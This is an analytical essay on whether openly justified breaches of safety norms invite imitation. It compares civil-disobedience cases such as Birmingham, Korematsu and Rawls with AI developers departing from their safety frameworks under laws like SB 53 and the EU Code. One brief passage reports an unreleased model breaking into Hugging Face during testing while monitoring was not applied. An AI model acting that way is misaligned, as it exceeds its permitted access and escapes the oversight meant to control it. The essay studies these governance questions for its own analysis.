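# Whether publicly justified deviations from safety norms invite imitation by less careful actors

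## What it means to break a safety norm openly, and how an example can spread

An actor deviates openly from a safety norm when it breaks the norm in public and gives reasons meant to justify doing so. The usual worry is that after a careful actor breaks a rule on good grounds, others with worse grounds or worse judgment may break it too. This imitation objection is familiar from debates about protest and whistleblowing, and it now applies to the companies that build the most advanced AI systems.

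Suppose an AI developer has published a policy promising not to release any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until it has filters that reliably block such help. It then builds such a model. Two competitors have just released similar models with weak filters. The developer announces that its own filters are not ready but that it will release the model anyway, because holding back alone would protect nobody. This case is invented but plausible. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote into its policy that it "may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the line drew criticism.

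### The terms

A safety norm is any rule or shared expectation meant to keep an activity from causing serious harm. It may be a law or a voluntary commitment, like the promise in the example.

Careful and less careful actors differ in how well they judge and limit the risks of what they do. Their descriptions of themselves don't show this difference, since no company advertises itself as less careful. A company can also be careful in one area and lax in another. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had a published safety policy but was not running its monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. So a company that copies a careful actor may sincerely believe that it is careful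 too.

Much of the vocabulary for open breaches comes from the philosophy of civil disobedience, a public and conscientious breach of law meant to change a law or policy. In John Rawls's 1971 account, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, the protester acts openly and gives the authorities fair notice. A looser reading also counts an act as open if the person hides it at first but soon admits it and explains why, as activists might after taking animals from a laboratory. The looser reading suits open deviations in general, since others can learn from an example even if they hear about it a week later.

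An AI developer that departs from its own policy is an unusual protester, though, because it wrote and administers the rule and usually wants to benefit from breaking it. A closer parallel may be what philosophers call rule departure, in which an official deliberately declines, for reasons of conscience, to carry out a duty of the office, as when a police officer chooses not to arrest an offender.

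The same literature has a small version of the imitation objection. Joseph Raz wrote in 1979 that one advantage of non-violent protest is that it does not encourage violence in other situations where violence would be wrong, as even a justified use of violence may. This objection is awkward to answer because it applies even when the first act was justified, so a better defence of that act does not rebut it.

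### Hidden breaches, exceptions and revisions

While a breach stays hidden, others go on believing that everyone follows the norm. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported on an outside review that found the leading AI companies had "quietly backed away from some safety protocols". Dropping a protocol without saying so is not an open deviation. Rivals may still copy it once they find out, but they will have to come up with their own justification.

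Using an exception that a rule itself allows does not break the rule. An ambulance, for example, may run a red light. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Union's code of practice for advanced AI, in the Future of Life Institute's English text, lets a developer depart from certain listed security measures if it puts in place others that achieve the same objectives. Some developers' policies contain a broader escape clause that sets out when the developer may stop following the requirements. If the developer in the example had such a clause and met its terms, it would not be breaking its policy, though onlookers might not notice or care about the difference.

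A revision changes a norm through the norm's own procedure and replaces the rule for everyone it covers, whereas a deviation exempts one act and leaves the rule in place. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its policy, after it concluded that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the policy's critical threshold for cyberattack ability. Anthropic, a rival developer, changed its own policy the same year. A revision can tighten a rule as well as loosen it. By the time of its announcement, OpenAI had made a new form of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which required about 20% more computing, according to Constantin.

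Revising a rule is harder to distinguish from deviating from it when the rule binds only the party that wrote it. A developer that cannot meet one of its own requirements can delete it and be in full compliance within days. Such a revision has the same effect as a deviation, and it may even be easier to copy, because it leaves a finished text that another company can adopt.

### Four routes from one breach to the next

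In the same example, a smaller company with weaker tests and fewer safety staff watches the developer release its model. Four things could make the smaller company more likely to do the same.

When a respected firm drops a safety promise and goes ahead with a release, a smaller company sees that the rule is being broken. People judge what a norm really demands partly by what others do, so the promise looks more optional than it did. This effect requires only that the smaller company learn of the release, whether from a leak or a press conference.

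The smaller company also gains a reason for going ahead. The first developer had to work out and defend the argument that holding back alone would protect nobody. The smaller company can repeat it without doing that work, even in circumstances where it is false. The argument also becomes a little truer each time a company goes ahead because its rivals are doing so, since the next company then has one more rival going ahead.

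An unpunished breach can also encourage imitation by making later punishment less likely. Regulators, customers, employees and journalists who let the first breach pass will find it harder to punish the second, if only because they would look inconsistent. A persuasive justification may well make them more lenient, but they set the same precedent when they let an unexplained breach pass.

Finally, the smaller company may lose customers to the developer's early release if it complies and waits for its own filters. This pressure doesn't depend on what anyone thinks about norms, and the smaller company need not know that a breach took place, only that its sales are falling. In 2023, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, raised a related worry that cautious developers might slow down to avoid risks while incautious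 ones moved ahead as fast as they could. The pressure in that scenario comes from incautious developers, whereas in the imitation objection it comes from a careful developer that joins them.

Of the ways an example can spread, only the reuse of a developer's reasons depends on a public justification. If a developer broke a norm without explaining why, others would have no argument to borrow, but they would still see the breach, learn how regulators respond and lose customers to that developer. The same is true if the justification is so narrow that few others can use it. If most copying comes from competition, the quality of the stated reasons will have little effect on how many developers copy the breach.

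Examples can also raise standards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a race to the top, as opposed to a race to the bottom, in which rivals match each other's lower standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had persuaded them to join. He writes that once a few had done so, those companies "almost without fail" took much more interest in the practice. This is an executive's account of his own firm's good influence, and he gives no count of cases. If it is accurate, though, AI developers watch each other closely and adjust, which is a good part of what the imitation objection assumes. Lower standards may not spread in the same way. Recruits may reward a company for caution, but few would choose an employer because it was less careful, so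 a race to the bottom would have to be driven mainly by commercial pressure.

### A forecast and a test of principle

People who object to a deviation by asking "what if others do the same?" may have either of two questions in mind. One is the causal question of whether this act will lead others to break the norm, and how many of them will do so without justification. Answering it requires a forecast based on evidence about the actors, their incentives and their past behaviour.

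The other is the hypothetical test, "what if everyone did this?" An act passes if the principle behind it would be acceptable as a general practice, whether or not anyone actually copies it. Someone who crosses a newly seeded lawn at night, unseen, sets no example, but the act still fails the test because the grass would die if everyone did the same.

The principle can also pass while the forecast is bad. Suppose the developer's principle is to release without the filters only if rivals' models already give the same dangerous help to anyone who asks and independent testers have confirmed this. If every developer that met both conditions did the same, perhaps little extra harm would follow, and the principle would pass. But the forecast could still be bad, because developers that don't meet the conditions may persuade themselves that they do. A defender who shows that the principle is sound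 therefore hasn't yet addressed copying, and a critic who objects to the principle won't be satisfied by a reassuring forecast.

Answering these two questions doesn't settle who is responsible if others copy the deviation. Someone could be certain that others will copy it and still blame only the imitators, or could expect no imitation but think the first actor would share the blame if it happened.

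### Safety frameworks for AI

In AI, the norm is usually a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which model capabilities call for which protections. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company tried it that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

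In a typical framework, the developer promises that if a model reaches a defined level of ability, called a capability threshold, it will put stronger protections in place before going further. It tests its models at intervals to see whether they have reached the threshold. Under the version of OpenAI's framework that METR analysed, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known biological threat. OpenAI may not then release the model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if, for instance, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI then needs safeguards even during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

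Safeguards come in two main kinds. One limits what users can do with a model, through filters, monitoring, and training it to refuse certain requests. The other protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, because a thief could run the model without filters.

METR also counted how many of the twelve frameworks included certain elements. All twelve had protections against misuse, nine set capability thresholds, and nine gave conditions for halting a release. All twelve also included provisions for updating the framework, but only eight gave conditions for halting development. The count predates the revisions of 2026.

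An AI developer writes its own safety framework and is mostly responsible for enforcing it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. The people who decide whether to follow the framework are therefore also under commercial pressure to deviate from it.

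Until recently, that and embarrassment were the only enforcement. On September 29, 2025, California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), whose main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The act lists the topics a framework must cover, including thresholds, but lets each developer decide how high to set its thresholds. A developer that breaks its own framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company the rule covers. Only the state's attorney general can bring the case. New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the same subject, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating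 the Frontier* (2026).

Under SB 53, a developer under pressure is much safer revising its framework than breaking it. Breaking the framework is illegal, while revising it requires the developer to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The legislature reasonably wanted accountability, but the rule also guarantees that there will be public justifications for other companies to borrow.

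The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on the providers of the most advanced models, and the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way of meeting them. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies with the Act. For companies that do sign, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the Code, so following it is largely no longer voluntary once they have signed. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million since August 2, 2026.

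The Code's safety chapter goes further than SB 53. Signatories commit to proceed with a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable, by criteria they must justify. When they assess their framework, at least once a year for a model on the market, they must review any cases where they did not follow it, and why. If they update the framework, they must log how and why, and give the Commission's AI Office access to the new version within five business days, so a regulator can read the reasons whether or not competitors can.

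Developers have made some safety commitments that the law still does not require. In May 2026 OpenAI split its commitments between two documents. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal requirements, including SB 53 and the EU Code (OpenAI, 2026). The Preparedness Framework remains in place and includes practices that go beyond current law. If OpenAI openly dropped one of those practices, it might well break no law, but it would still be departing from a safety norm in front of its competitors.

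## The case that an open deviation will be copied by those with worse reasons

Set out in steps, the imitation objection runs like this:

1. When a careful actor openly breaks a safety norm, other actors become more likely to break it.
2. Some of those others have worse reasons or take less care, so their breaches do harm that the first breach did not.
3. The expected harm of the extra breaches is greater than the good the first breach does.
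4. An actor should not break a safety norm if it can expect the breach to cause more harm than good, counting what others do in response.
5. So the careful actor should keep to the norm, even if it would have had good grounds to break it with nobody watching.

Premises 1 to 3 are forecasts and premise 4 is a moral claim, so a critic can dispute either the predictions or the moral claim. Rawls set strict conditions on disobedience that would keep copying rare, while the philosophers Ronald Dworkin and Richard Wasserstrom doubted that much copying would follow.

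The forecasts depend on more assumptions than they seem to. In *Civil Disobedience and State Anxiety*, Chong-Ming Lim identifies three beliefs behind American officials' fears about disobedience: that it is contagious, that the institutions it affects are fragile, and that those institutions are worth protecting. Lim also distinguishes two kinds of contagion, mimicry, in which other people repeat the same kind of act, and spillover, in which the act leads to other kinds of lawbreaking, such as when a march ends in looting. The premises above require only mimicry, except that Premise 3 also requires some fragility, because people can break certain rules in large numbers without doing much damage. Lim's example is a mass refusal to wear seatbelts, which might leave the rest of a transport ministry's authority intact.

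### Birmingham and the Eisenhower commission

Americans argued over most of these premises in the 1960s, after civil rights marchers openly broke the law. On April 10, 1963, an Alabama judge ordered the leaders of protests in Birmingham not to parade without a permit. The judge issued the order at the city's request, without hearing the other side. The next day four of the leaders held a press conference and handed out a statement explaining why they would disobey. They wrote that they had obeyed federal injunctions in the past, but that Alabama's officials were using the courts to preserve segregation. On Good Friday about 50 people marched behind Martin Luther King, Ralph Abernathy and Fred Shuttlesworth. A state court later sentenced eight ministers to five days in jail and a $50 fine each.

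The ministers' defiance of the court order was an unusually clear case of open deviation. They announced it in advance, gave their reasons and expected to go to jail. In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless upheld their convictions by five votes to four. Justice Potter Stewart wrote for the majority that they should have asked the Alabama courts to lift the order before breaking it, because "no man can be judge in his own case", however righteous his motives.

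Stewart pointed out that other courts had already applied this rule to segregationists. Alabama's highest court had used it against members of a white supremacist organisation who disobeyed an injunction. A federal appeals court had used it against John Kasper, who told a crowd in Clinton, Tennessee, that a court order protecting the integration of the local high school meant nothing. If the Supreme Court had excused the ministers because their reasons were good, lower courts would have had to weigh the reasons of people like Kasper. This argument is about equal treatment and doesn't depend on anyone copying the march.

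Chief Justice Earl Warren, dissenting, denied that the ministers had judged their own case. Their organisation had asked for a permit, and the city's police commissioner, Eugene "Bull" Connor, had replied, "I will picket you over to the City Jail." After the marches, the ministers promptly asked the courts to rule on the order. Warren thought defying the order to challenge it was no more disrespectful than breaking a statute to test it. In 1969, the Supreme Court held the parade ordinance behind the order unconstitutional (Encyclopedia.com, *Walker v. Birmingham 388 U.S. 307 (1967)*). The ministers had been right about the law, but the imitation objection already grants that the first people to deviate may be right.

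Justice Abe Fortas joined the dissents in Walker, but the following year he published a booklet, *Concerning Dissent and Civil Disobedience* (1968, reprinted 1989), in which he sounded much more like Stewart. According to Time's *Activist Fortas*, he explained that speaking trips to college campuses had "got me scared". He wrote that a good motive gives nobody immunity and that the individual "cannot pick and choose" among laws. He did allow disobedience of a law that itself offended fundamental values. That would cover a Black customer who sat down at a segregated lunch counter, but probably not a student who blocked a road to protest against the Vietnam War. Such a limit makes it harder for later lawbreakers to use the same justification, though a segregationist might well have said that integration orders offended his fundamental values.

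*To Establish Justice, to Insure Domestic Tranquility* (1969), the final report of President Lyndon Johnson's commission on violence, makes the most direct claims about copying. The commission's thirteen members split over its chapter on civil disobedience. Seven of them, not including the chairman, Milton Eisenhower, blamed open lawbreaking for the disorder on American campuses. They pointed to governors who had defied court orders, civil rights leaders who had defied injunctions and striking teachers who had ignored judges. They found it "not surprising that college students, following adult example," had wrecked laboratory equipment and occupied classrooms. Their evidence was the opinion of the head of a large university and the fact that the defiance came before the disorder.

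The commission gave a better example elsewhere. After students forcibly took over the telephone system at Brandeis University, students in Britain, France, Germany and Italy tried to do the same within ten days. A telephone system is an unusual target, so coincidence is unlikely. But the European students may have copied only the method, and might have occupied something else had they never heard of Brandeis. The Brandeis takeover was also violent, so it is weak evidence of how a restrained and well-argued breach would influence others.

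The commission's staff were more cautious in a chapter that all thirteen members endorsed. Under the heading "The Problem of Contagion", they cited a study of about 300 young Black people who had taken part in civil disobedience in a western city, which found almost no delinquency among them and no dropping out of school. The staff concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show that limited disobedience leads to disrespect for law or to crime. But the study followed participants, and the imitation objection is about people who watch. On the effect on society at large, the staff cited one of their consultants, who had found that protests threatening public order had become a habitual response to grievances in India. They warned that Americans might one day block an intersection to get a traffic light. They didn't consider what Indian politics would have been like without its tradition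 of disobedience.

Lim complains that people who assert contagion seldom explain how it works and prefer alarming anecdotes to systematic data. That seems a fair criticism of the seven commissioners. Their colleague Patricia Harris wrote at the time that no data before the commission showed a significant relationship between conscientious disobedience and violence. She added that she had herself refused to obey segregation laws.

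Judge Leon Higginbotham, another member outside the majority, objected to the seven's suggestion that one person or a small group could test a law in court while everyone else went on obeying it. He asked whether the rest of Montgomery's Black residents should have stayed at the back of the bus while Rosa Parks litigated. If they and others had waited, he thought, probably none of the major civil rights statutes would have passed. In his account, it was good that others followed the first protesters, because their reasons were just as strong. The objection therefore depends on Premise 2, because copying does harm only when the copiers have worse reasons or take less care.

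### If one actor may judge, so may the others

The seven commissioners also made an argument that does not depend on evidence of copying. If a civil libertarian may break the law in good conscience, they wrote, "the segregationist is endowed with the same choice of conscience". The Eisenhower commission's staff quoted a sharper version from Burke Marshall, who had run the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division. If the decision to break the law depended on individual conscience, Marshall wrote in 1965, it was hard to see how King was in a better legal position than Ross Barnett. As governor of Mississippi, Barnett had defied federal court orders to keep James Meredith, a Black student, out of the state university. Marshall observed that Barnett also believed deeply in his cause and was willing to go to jail.

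Under the parity argument, anyone who claims a right to decide when a rule binds must grant the same right to everyone else under the rule. Joseph Raz reached a similar conclusion in 1979 from the purpose of rights. He observed that nobody needs a right in order to do the right thing, but people often need one in order to do what they should not do. A right to civil disobedience would therefore protect political opponents and bad causes too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz held that people have such a right only in states that deny them their right to take part in politics. In his view, the law elsewhere already protects that right, so people there have no right to disobey.

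The parity argument works best against an actor that rests its case on sincerity. The Birmingham ministers rested theirs on the claims that the order was unconstitutional and that Alabama's courts did not apply equal justice. A segregationist might have felt as strongly as they did, but he couldn't have truthfully made the same claims. Higginbotham added that the civil rights leaders' powerful opponents in the South had often used violence or broken their oaths of office, and that many of them, unlike King, had been unwilling to accept the penalty. The courts never tested Barnett's willingness to go to jail. The Fifth Circuit (1965), the federal appeals court whose orders he had defied, dropped the charges without a trial, although a dissenting judge thought them grave enough to require one. King and his colleagues got five days in jail, so if the courts treated the two sides unequally, they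 treated the marchers more harshly.

Even so, an actor can't escape parity just by giving true reasons, because someone has to decide whether they are true. The AI developer in the earlier example releases a model without adequate filters because its rivals' models already give the same dangerous help. That reason is a factual claim, and a company for which it is false isn't entitled to use it. But if the developer acts on its own finding that the claim is true, a less careful company can ask to act on its own finding too. The developer can reply that the other company has its facts wrong, but it can't object to that company deciding alone, because it did the same.

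### A justification that others can pick up

Justice Robert Jackson's dissent in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944) gives one account of how a justification spreads. In 1942 General John DeWitt ordered everyone of Japanese ancestry to leave large areas of the West Coast. Fred Korematsu, an American citizen born in California, stayed near his home, and a court convicted him for it. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction. The government sent more than 120,000 people to camps, according to the Institute for Justice's *Korematsu v. United States (1944)*.

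Jackson said that he couldn't tell whether the army had acted reasonably, and that courts were in no position to find out. He objected to the Court's explanation of why the order was constitutional. A military order seldom outlasts the emergency, and the next commander may revoke it. If a commander oversteps the Constitution, it is "an incident". But if judges approve what he did, they turn it into a principle that "lies about like a loaded weapon" for any authority with a plausible claim of urgent need. Jackson thought that each use would fix the principle more firmly in the law and extend it to new purposes.

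Jackson's recent example was Hirabayashi v. United States, the 1943 case in which he had gone along with the Court in upholding a curfew on the same group of people. The chief justice had guarded that opinion, Jackson wrote, "as carefully as language will do", and Jackson quoted three passages in which the Court insisted that it was deciding only about the curfew, a mild and temporary restriction. The next year the majority relied on the principle in Hirabayashi to uphold the removal of people from their homes, a much harsher restriction with no fixed end.

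This should worry anyone who hopes that a carefully worded justification will make a deviation hard to copy. But the case is narrow. The same court stretched its own precedent about eighteen months later to cover further orders in the same military programme. Unrelated parties with different interests might have found the curfew ruling much less useful. Lower courts must also follow the Supreme Court, whereas no AI developer has to accept another's reasons for releasing a model.

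The nearest equivalent to Korematsu would be a regulator that reviews a developer's reasons for breaking a norm and declares them sound. A second developer could then cite the regulator's approval as well as the first developer's argument. This could cause trouble even if the regulator was right. The legal scholar Kent Greenawalt made this point about civil disobedience in 1987, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary. Even when officials correctly excuse a justified breach, citizens may feel less restraint about unjustified acts that look similar.

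Jackson's solution was to leave the army answerable for what it did and to refuse it the Court's approval. An actor that followed his advice would break the norm only as an emergency measure, say so openly, and not ask anyone to rule that the norm allowed it. Others would then have less to cite, though they could still point to the example and claim to face a similar emergency.

### Actors that overrate their own care

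"A plausible claim of urgent need" is also only as reliable as the person who assesses the need. In Korematsu that person was DeWitt. The courts had taken no evidence on whether his orders were necessary, so the justices had to rely on what Jackson called his "unsworn, self-serving statement". Justice Frank Murphy, who also dissented, found many flaws in DeWitt's report. DeWitt had claimed that time was short, yet nearly four months passed between the attack on Pearl Harbor and the first exclusion order. The report even called the absence of sabotage "a disturbing and confirming indication" that sabotage would come. Since actual sabotage would have confirmed the danger too, no evidence could have shown DeWitt that he was wrong.

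Murphy also noted that Britain had used a more careful method. Early in the war, 112 British tribunals examined about 74,000 German and Austrian residents within six months. They interned about 2,000 and freed some 64,000 from internment and special restrictions. Some of DeWitt's errors may have been dishonest, since the Institute for Justice says later research showed that the government misled the Supreme Court with evidence it knew to be unreliable. But an honest general who followed the reasoning in DeWitt's report would have reached the same conclusion.

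Suppose a careful developer says that others may follow its example only if they have made the remaining risk small. Each company then judges for itself whether it meets that condition. A company that judges risk badly is likely to underestimate what its model can do and overestimate what its filters can stop, and both mistakes make the condition look satisfied. The least careful companies, which the condition is meant to stop, are therefore the most likely to conclude wrongly that they meet it.

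Suppose the condition allows a release if the chance of serious harm is below 5%. One developer faces a true risk of 4%, estimates it correctly and goes ahead. Of two companies watching, one faces a true risk of 20% but underestimates it by a factor of five, so it also arrives at 4% and goes ahead. The other faces a true risk of 4% but cautiously doubles it to 8% and holds back, although its release would have met the condition. The only company that follows the first developer is therefore the one whose true risk is above the limit.

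This argument is about how self-administered tests work. It doesn't establish how often companies make such mistakes, which would require evidence. One example is the mistake OpenAI made with the model that broke into Hugging Face.

However, a truly careless company may not bother with conditions at all. Such a company would have released its model whatever the careful developer did, so the careful developer's example would have made no difference. The companies whose breaches would do the most harm may be the ones that an example influences least.

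### Adding up the cost of an example

The harm that others do after a deviation is therefore the wrong thing to count. The cost of the example is only the part of that harm that would not have happened without it. For each other actor, take the chance that it deviates after the example, subtract the chance that it would have deviated without the example, and multiply the difference by the harm its deviation would do. Then add up the results:

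cost of the example = Σ (*a* − *b*) × *h*

Here *a* is an actor's chance of deviating after the example, *b* is its chance without the example, and *h* is the harm its deviation would do. Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that five other actors are watching, that a deviation by any of them would do 20 units of harm, and that the first deviation does 10 units of good.

| Each actor's chance without the example | Each actor's chance after it | Cost of the example | Benefit minus cost |
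|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 15 | −5 |
| 0.35 | 0.45 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.42 | 0.45 | 3 | +7 |

If the example raises each actor's chance of deviating from 0.30 to 0.45, the expected harm is 5 × 0.15 × 20 = 15, which outweighs the benefit of 10, and the imitation objection succeeds. If the chance would have reached 0.42 anyway, perhaps because of commercial pressure, the example adds only 0.03, the expected harm is 3, and the objection fails. The harm equals the benefit when the example itself raises the chance by 0.10.

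An observer couldn't tell these situations apart by watching what happened next, because in every row an average of 2.25 of the five actors go on to deviate. Comparing the rate before and after doesn't help either. Suppose the chance of deviating was 0.30 last year and competition would have pushed it to 0.42 this year with or without an example. The observer sees a rise from 0.30 to 0.45 and blames the example for 15 units of harm when it caused 3. To do better, the observer would need to know how similar actors behaved where no one had set an example.

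The dispute over premises 1 to 3 depends on this counterfactual, which neither side had established in the 1960s. The seven commissioners knew that campus disorder had followed the civil rights marches. But students also had the war and the draft to protest against, and they had seen segregationist governors defy the courts. To blame the marchers, the commissioners needed some reason to think that students would have occupied fewer buildings if the marchers had obeyed. Harris was right that they had no such evidence, though that doesn't prove the marches had no influence. Barnett is an even weaker example of imitation. He defied the courts over Meredith in 1962, the year before the Birmingham march, and white officials across the South had been resisting desegregation for years by then. Marshall's comparison of Barnett with King works as a point about parity, but it gives no reason to think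 that either man was following the other.

The illustration treats all five actors as alike, but real actors differ. A reckless company that would do 60 units of harm, and whose chance of deviating rises from 0.90 to 0.92, adds only 1.2 units of expected harm. A hesitant company that would do 20 units of harm, and whose chance rises from 0.10 to 0.40, adds 6. So a developer worried about the example it sets should perhaps think less about its worst competitor than about companies that are still undecided.

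Some terms in the sum can also be negative. If the authorities punish the first deviation harshly, others may be less likely to try it. Lim mentions such chilling effects as one reason disobedience may not spread. When a later actor's reasons are as good as the first actor's, as Higginbotham believed of the protesters who followed Rosa Parks, the later deviation does good, and some of that good is due to the first actor's example.

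The total harm may also be more or less than the sum of the individual harm figures. Once one company has released a model that helps novices build a biological weapon, a second such model may add little danger. But if a norm survives only as long as everyone keeps it, one extra breach could destroy most of its value.

When the developer in the running example says that holding back alone would protect nobody, it in effect makes a claim about *b*, because it implies that at least some of its rivals will go ahead whatever it does. If all of them will, the developer has a good reason to release the model and its example does very little harm. If the claim is false, the release does less good than the developer supposes and the example does more harm. Its justification and its answer to the imitation objection both depend on the same forecast about its rivals, and a developer that wants to release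 its model has every incentive to believe that forecast.

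## The reply that strict conditions keep copying rare

A defender of open deviation can accept that people copy examples and still expect a particular example to do little harm. The defender argues that the careful actor breaks the norm only after meeting demanding conditions, and states those conditions when explaining the decision. Anyone who follows the whole example must meet them too, and the defender expects that most people with worse reasons will be unable or unwilling to do so.

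A condition can limit copying because someone who hasn't met it can't honestly cite the first breach as a precedent. That does little to stop people who are dishonest or who wrongly believe they qualify. A condition can also make the act itself slower, riskier or more expensive, which affects those people too. Martin Luther King and John Rawls, whose lists of conditions are the best known, relied on both effects.

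### King's reply to the clergymen

In *Letter from Birmingham Jail*, King (1963) replied to eight clergymen who had called the Birmingham protests "unwise and untimely". He granted that their worry about lawbreaking was legitimate, since he was also urging people to obey the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools. If he could choose which laws to obey, segregationists could apparently do the same.

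King answered by restricting both the laws that people may break and how they may break them. He wrote that a law is unjust if a majority imposes it on a minority without being bound by it, or if it applies to people who had no vote in making it. In some Alabama counties with Black majorities, no Black resident was registered to vote. White Southerners who defied integration orders could hardly say that anyone had kept them from voting. King added that a law can be fair as written and unjust in use, as when Birmingham used its parade ordinance to preserve segregation. This last test is easier to abuse, because almost anyone who loses under a neutral rule can complain that officials are misapplying it.

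He also described four steps in a nonviolent campaign: gathering facts, negotiating, "self purification" and only then direct action. In September 1962 Birmingham's merchants had promised, among other things, to take down their humiliating racial signs, and local Black leaders had suspended demonstrations in return, but the signs stayed up. Volunteers then attended workshops where they asked themselves whether they could endure jail and take blows without hitting back. The leaders also postponed the protests until after a mayoral run-off. These steps take time, so they exclude people who act on impulse. The workshops probably also screened out volunteers who might have turned a march into a fight.

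The protester then had to act "openly, lovingly, and with a willingness to accept the penalty". King contrasted this with the "rabid segregationist", who evades or defies the law. Each condition excludes different people. Openness excludes bombers, who would soon be in prison if they acted openly. According to King, Birmingham had seen more unsolved bombings of Black homes and churches than any other city in the country. Acting lovingly excludes the white mothers who screamed racial abuse in front of television cameras in New Orleans, whom openness alone wouldn't have excluded. King used them as his example of people who break the law hatefully in another printing of the letter, Natural Law, Natural Rights, and American Constitutionalism's *Letter from a Birmingham Jail*. Accepting the penalty excludes people who want to defy a law and escape punishment, though perhaps not Governor Barnett,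 if Burke Marshall was right that he was willing to go to jail.

### Rawls's conditions and whom they exclude

In *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls set out a more systematic list of conditions. He wrote it for a "nearly just" society, a democracy that mostly works well but still seriously violates some people's rights.

Rawls's protester acts in public and gives fair notice, which excludes anyone who depends on secrecy, such as a tax cheat or an arsonist. Notice is the more demanding requirement, because it gives the police a chance to prevent the act. Rawls also required the protester to appeal to principles of justice that the community already shares, not to group interest or self-interest alone. A factory owner who announces that he is dumping waste to save money is acting openly but fails this last condition, so he can't claim to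 be following the protester's example.

Requiring nonviolence excludes people who hope to win by frightening others. Rawls did not reject force in principle, but he thought that injuring people or interfering with their liberties obscures the message, and that civil disobedience may warn but "is not itself a threat". The requirement reduces the harm of each copy as well as the number of copies, because a copier with bad reasons who stays nonviolent will usually do less damage.

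Rawls required the injustice to be substantial and clear. He had in mind mainly violations of equal liberty, as when a society denies a minority the right to vote, own property or practise its religion, and blatant denials of equal opportunity. He advised against disobedience over most tax laws and economic policies, even unjust ones, because judging them takes statistics, speculation and "plain hunch". He wrote that the influence of self-interest and prejudice is hard to check in such disputes, whereas anyone can see when a group is barred from voting. The condition therefore guards against self-deception, though it would also exclude many people who are sincere and some who are right. By the same reasoning, an AI developer's forecast that its rivals will go ahead anyway is a poor basis for an exception to a safety norm.

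The protester must also have tried legal means in good faith and failed, which excludes the impatient. Rawls thought it enough that past efforts had shown the majority to be "immovable or apathetic". He did not require people to exhaust every legal means, since they can always make one more speech. In extreme cases, such as a law forbidding the religion of a defenceless minority, he thought there might be no duty to try legal means first.

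Finally, the protester accepts the legal consequences. Rawls wrote that being completely open and nonviolent gives "bond of one's sincerity". A bond is something a person stands to lose, and Rawls thought protesters needed to give one because it is hard to convince others that one is acting from conscience, "or even to be sure of this before oneself". He thought very honest people who trusted one another might be able to run a legal system that accepted a sincere belief in a law's injustice as a defence, but that as things are, such a system would presumably be unstable even in a nearly just state.

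Rawls's conditions for justified disobedience were only partly meant to limit imitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy links them both to the need to discourage disobedience from spreading and to its effectiveness. Teaching notes for a 2012 philosophy course, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Rawls, “The Justification of Civil Disobedience”*, raise the possibility that Rawls required a clear injustice to keep disobedience from becoming too widespread, but treat it as doubtful, partly because the heavy personal consequences already deter most people. Rawls mostly explained his conditions by saying that disobedience is a way of addressing the majority, which has to be able to understand it.

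### When too many groups have a good case

One of Rawls's conditions deals directly with the amount of disobedience. He accepted a form of the parity argument, which holds that if one minority is justified in disobeying, so is any other in relevantly similar circumstances. Two groups are similarly placed if they have suffered the same degree of injustice for the same length of time and their equally sincere legal appeals have failed. Many groups might meet this standard at once.

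Rawls feared that serious disorder could result if every group with good grounds to disobey did so. Beyond some point, widespread disobedience would break down respect for the law and the constitution. The public can also take in only so many appeals before it may lose sight of what each group is trying to say. Each group has a full right to disobey, but also a duty to a just constitution that their combined actions might damage.

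Rawls's solution was a political alliance among the minorities, which would give each a chance to exercise its right while keeping the total amount of protest within bounds. A lottery or a system of turns may be fair when people have equal claims to something that can't be divided, such as a single house, but he called such devices "completely unrealistic" for protest. He didn't specify the alliance's terms. In a hypothetical country that could absorb four campaigns a year, ten groups with good cases might combine some campaigns and delay others. Rawls admitted that such an alliance would be difficult to arrange, but thought it was not impossible with perceptive leadership.

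He expected the problem to be rare, because few groups would have such strong cases while also recognising a duty to the constitution. But he noticed that an injured minority is tempted to believe its claims are as strong as anyone's. He advised that it is often wise to presume that groups' claims are indistinguishable, even when some have weaker reasons. This avoids a quarrel over whose injustice is worst. It also means that a group with an excellent case may have to hold back to make room for groups that only think they have one.

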